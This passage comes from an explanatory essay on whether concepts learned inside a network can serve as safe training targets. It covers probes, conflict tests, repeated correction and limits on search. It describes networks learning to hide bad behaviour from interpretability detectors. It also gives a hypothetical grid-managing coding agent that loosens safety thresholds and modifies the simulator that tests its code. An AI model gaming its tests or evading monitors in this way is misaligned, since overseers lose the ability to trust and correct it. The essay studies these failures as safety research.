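The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but the purpose of a concept is to generalise from some cases to others. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the bound stays about as large if all outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. This doesn't cover all the ways a concept could generalise, so the theorem is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a learned concept can't be a safe target.

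### Keeping the same meaning while the system learns

Further training can change what an encoding means. Using the encoding as a reward makes this more likely, because the network may learn to represent bad behaviour in a way that the readout doesn't detect. As Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on the results of interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique", because the tools stop working when developers most need them.

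Experiments so far have given mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that a probe could still detect toxicity after a language model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the probe's output did not have this advantage, although retraining the probe helped. Toxicity is visible in a model's text, so anyone can label new examples for retraining. Labeling would be much harder for deception, which the study did not test.

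In *Features as Rewards*, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations they used. After 360 training steps, the probes worked essentially as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The researchers think it plausible that more optimisation would change this.

But freezing the encoding also stops the concept from improving. If the robot's d already counts cubic zirconia as diamond, freezing preserves the mistake while the rest of the robot gets better at finding cubic zirconia. The standard should therefore allow the value of d for an object to change, as long as d makes no more mistakes about diamonds after learning than before, including on imitations that the robot has only just become able to find. Engineers would have to repeat the search for high-scoring mistakes whenever the system's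 abilities grow.

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes proposes a way to keep updating the concept through learning. He accepts the objections for language models, where the same training signal updates everything. In his picture of the brain, failed predictions update beliefs, and rewards separately update desires. A reward can then depend on what the system believes without directly changing those beliefs in ways that evade detection. For example, people can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering.

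This separation doesn't remove every way to cheat. Byrnes imagines a system that has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers a deception detector. If the system happens to try the other one, the reward will reinforce that plan. He thinks the design deserves more research but may not be viable. He argues from an analogy with the brain, where he sees similar failures, not from experiments with AI systems.

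### Acting through the edited pathway

A goal can also fail when the encoding is perfect. Suppose d now detects only real diamonds, and an engineer intends it as the robot's goal, but price tags still activate w. The robot picks the object with the highest value of d + 2w.

| Object | d | w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond without a price tag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stone with a price tag | 0 | 1 | 2 |
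| Stone without a price tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot prefers the tagged stone to the untagged diamond. If nothing in the engineer's tests has a price tag, setting d will appear to control the robot's choices completely. But in a conflict test, where d favours one object and everything else that might affect the choice favours another, the robot would follow w every time.

This concern is realistic because, in the experiments on goals in existing networks, both the coding model and the maze network could produce their behaviour through mechanisms that the researchers' edits didn't change.

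Conflict tests need a list of rival influences, just as tests of generalisation need a list of correlates. An account of downstream use can extend this list by showing which other parts of the network affect the choice. It only has to show that those parts can't outweigh the edited pathway, not explain everything they do. In the robot, checking the weight of w is enough. In a large model, showing this would require much of the understanding that researchers still lack.

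### How high to set the bar

Some researchers hold that only a mechanistic account is good enough, since no amount of testing can cover all the plans that a powerful search could find. Because the search selects among so many plans, a mistake that occurs in only one in a million can decide what the system does. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds the practical argument that when researchers pursue both understanding and better scores on a metric, work on the metric crowds out work on understanding, so they should commit to one or the other.

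But to show that d encodes diamonds, a mechanistic account would have to explain how earlier layers compute d as well as how the network uses it. A jeweller can see what is wrong if the explanation is "hard and glittering", but people may be unable to tell whether an explanation of "human flourishing" is right if it is a formula with thousands of terms. Researchers have explained much of a small planner, the Sokoban network, and used the explanation to alter it. The claim that a similar account of a large model would make its goals safe has been argued for but not demonstrated, and Byrnes considers it a long shot that interpretability will ever let people detect every problematic thought.

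A second position sets a lower standard, requiring only causal control of the system's choices, tests that target likely mistakes, and repeated correction. Goodfire defends a similar approach for training in general. It compares today's training to a control system without feedback and wants to correct models during training instead of only evaluating them afterwards. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on such methods, but also describes the common worry that they will be too fragile to work and will still break the tools for auditing a model.

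Repeated correction can greatly reduce the risk if people find the mistakes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an imitation and each round of correction removes half of those that remain. After ten rounds, about one plan in a million is an imitation, and the chance that an imitation wins among 10,000 plans falls from over 99.99% to about 1%. If the planner can then compare ten times as many plans, it takes three or four more rounds to return to the same risk.

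The evidence on reward models is less encouraging than this example. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their theorem concerns fixed objectives, however, and they name continued learning of human preferences as one possible remedy. Designers also have to correct a mistake before it does irreversible harm, and the system must not prevent the correction. An experiment with a reward model can test that last condition only if the system is able to interfere.

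Limiting the search would lower the standard directly, because a planner that compares only a few plans will rarely come across an imitation. Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when an objective contains very little information about what people want, a certain degree of optimisation can do better than an uninformed policy. The theorem doesn't show how to find this degree or how large the benefit will be.

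Gui and colleagues chose a limit using one half of their data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always choosing the best of 32, this raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point over all 65. A program could check the answers to these tasks, and without such answers nobody would know where to set the limit.

The form of the limit matters too. Developers often penalise a system for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the divergence K. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this can fail when errors have heavy tails. For example, a system could behave normally 999 times out of 1,000 and once do something that gets a mistaken score of a million. Its average score rises by 1,000 although its behaviour has hardly changed. Putting an upper bound on the reward prevents this. The bound doesn't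 necessarily help with a planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan, because squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change their order.

A limited planner is also less useful than an unlimited one, and its developers may face pressure to relax the limit. Still, this position has the best experimental support of the four, as long as the search stays within the tested range.

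The last position is that no standard for a single concept can be enough, because a goal depends on how concepts combine. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also modifies the simulator that tests its code. Its concept of an outage could be perfectly accurate throughout, but its goal leaves out the safe grid that people wanted along with fewer outages.

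Adding concepts to the goal raises questions about how they interact. Byrnes's simple model of a critic adds up the values of all the concepts in a thought, so the thought of losing every diamond might score well because it involves diamonds. The critic would need to respond to the relation between "losing" and "diamond", and testing each concept separately wouldn't show whether it does. More concepts also increase the risk of error. Suppose each concept has its own imitations, which appear in one plan out of 1,000, and any imitation is enough for a plan to win. Among 100 plans, the risk that an imitation wins is 9.5% for a goal with one concept and 39% for a goal with five.

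One reply is to choose a concept that already contains the right combination, such as "what the user intends". The engineer then has to find only one encoding, but it must represent all the trade-offs correctly, and the argument from selection applies to it as much as to "diamond". Both this reply and the grid example are hypothetical. Testing the reply would require a planner that targets a single encoding of the user's intentions, and plans in which serving one of those intentions harms another.
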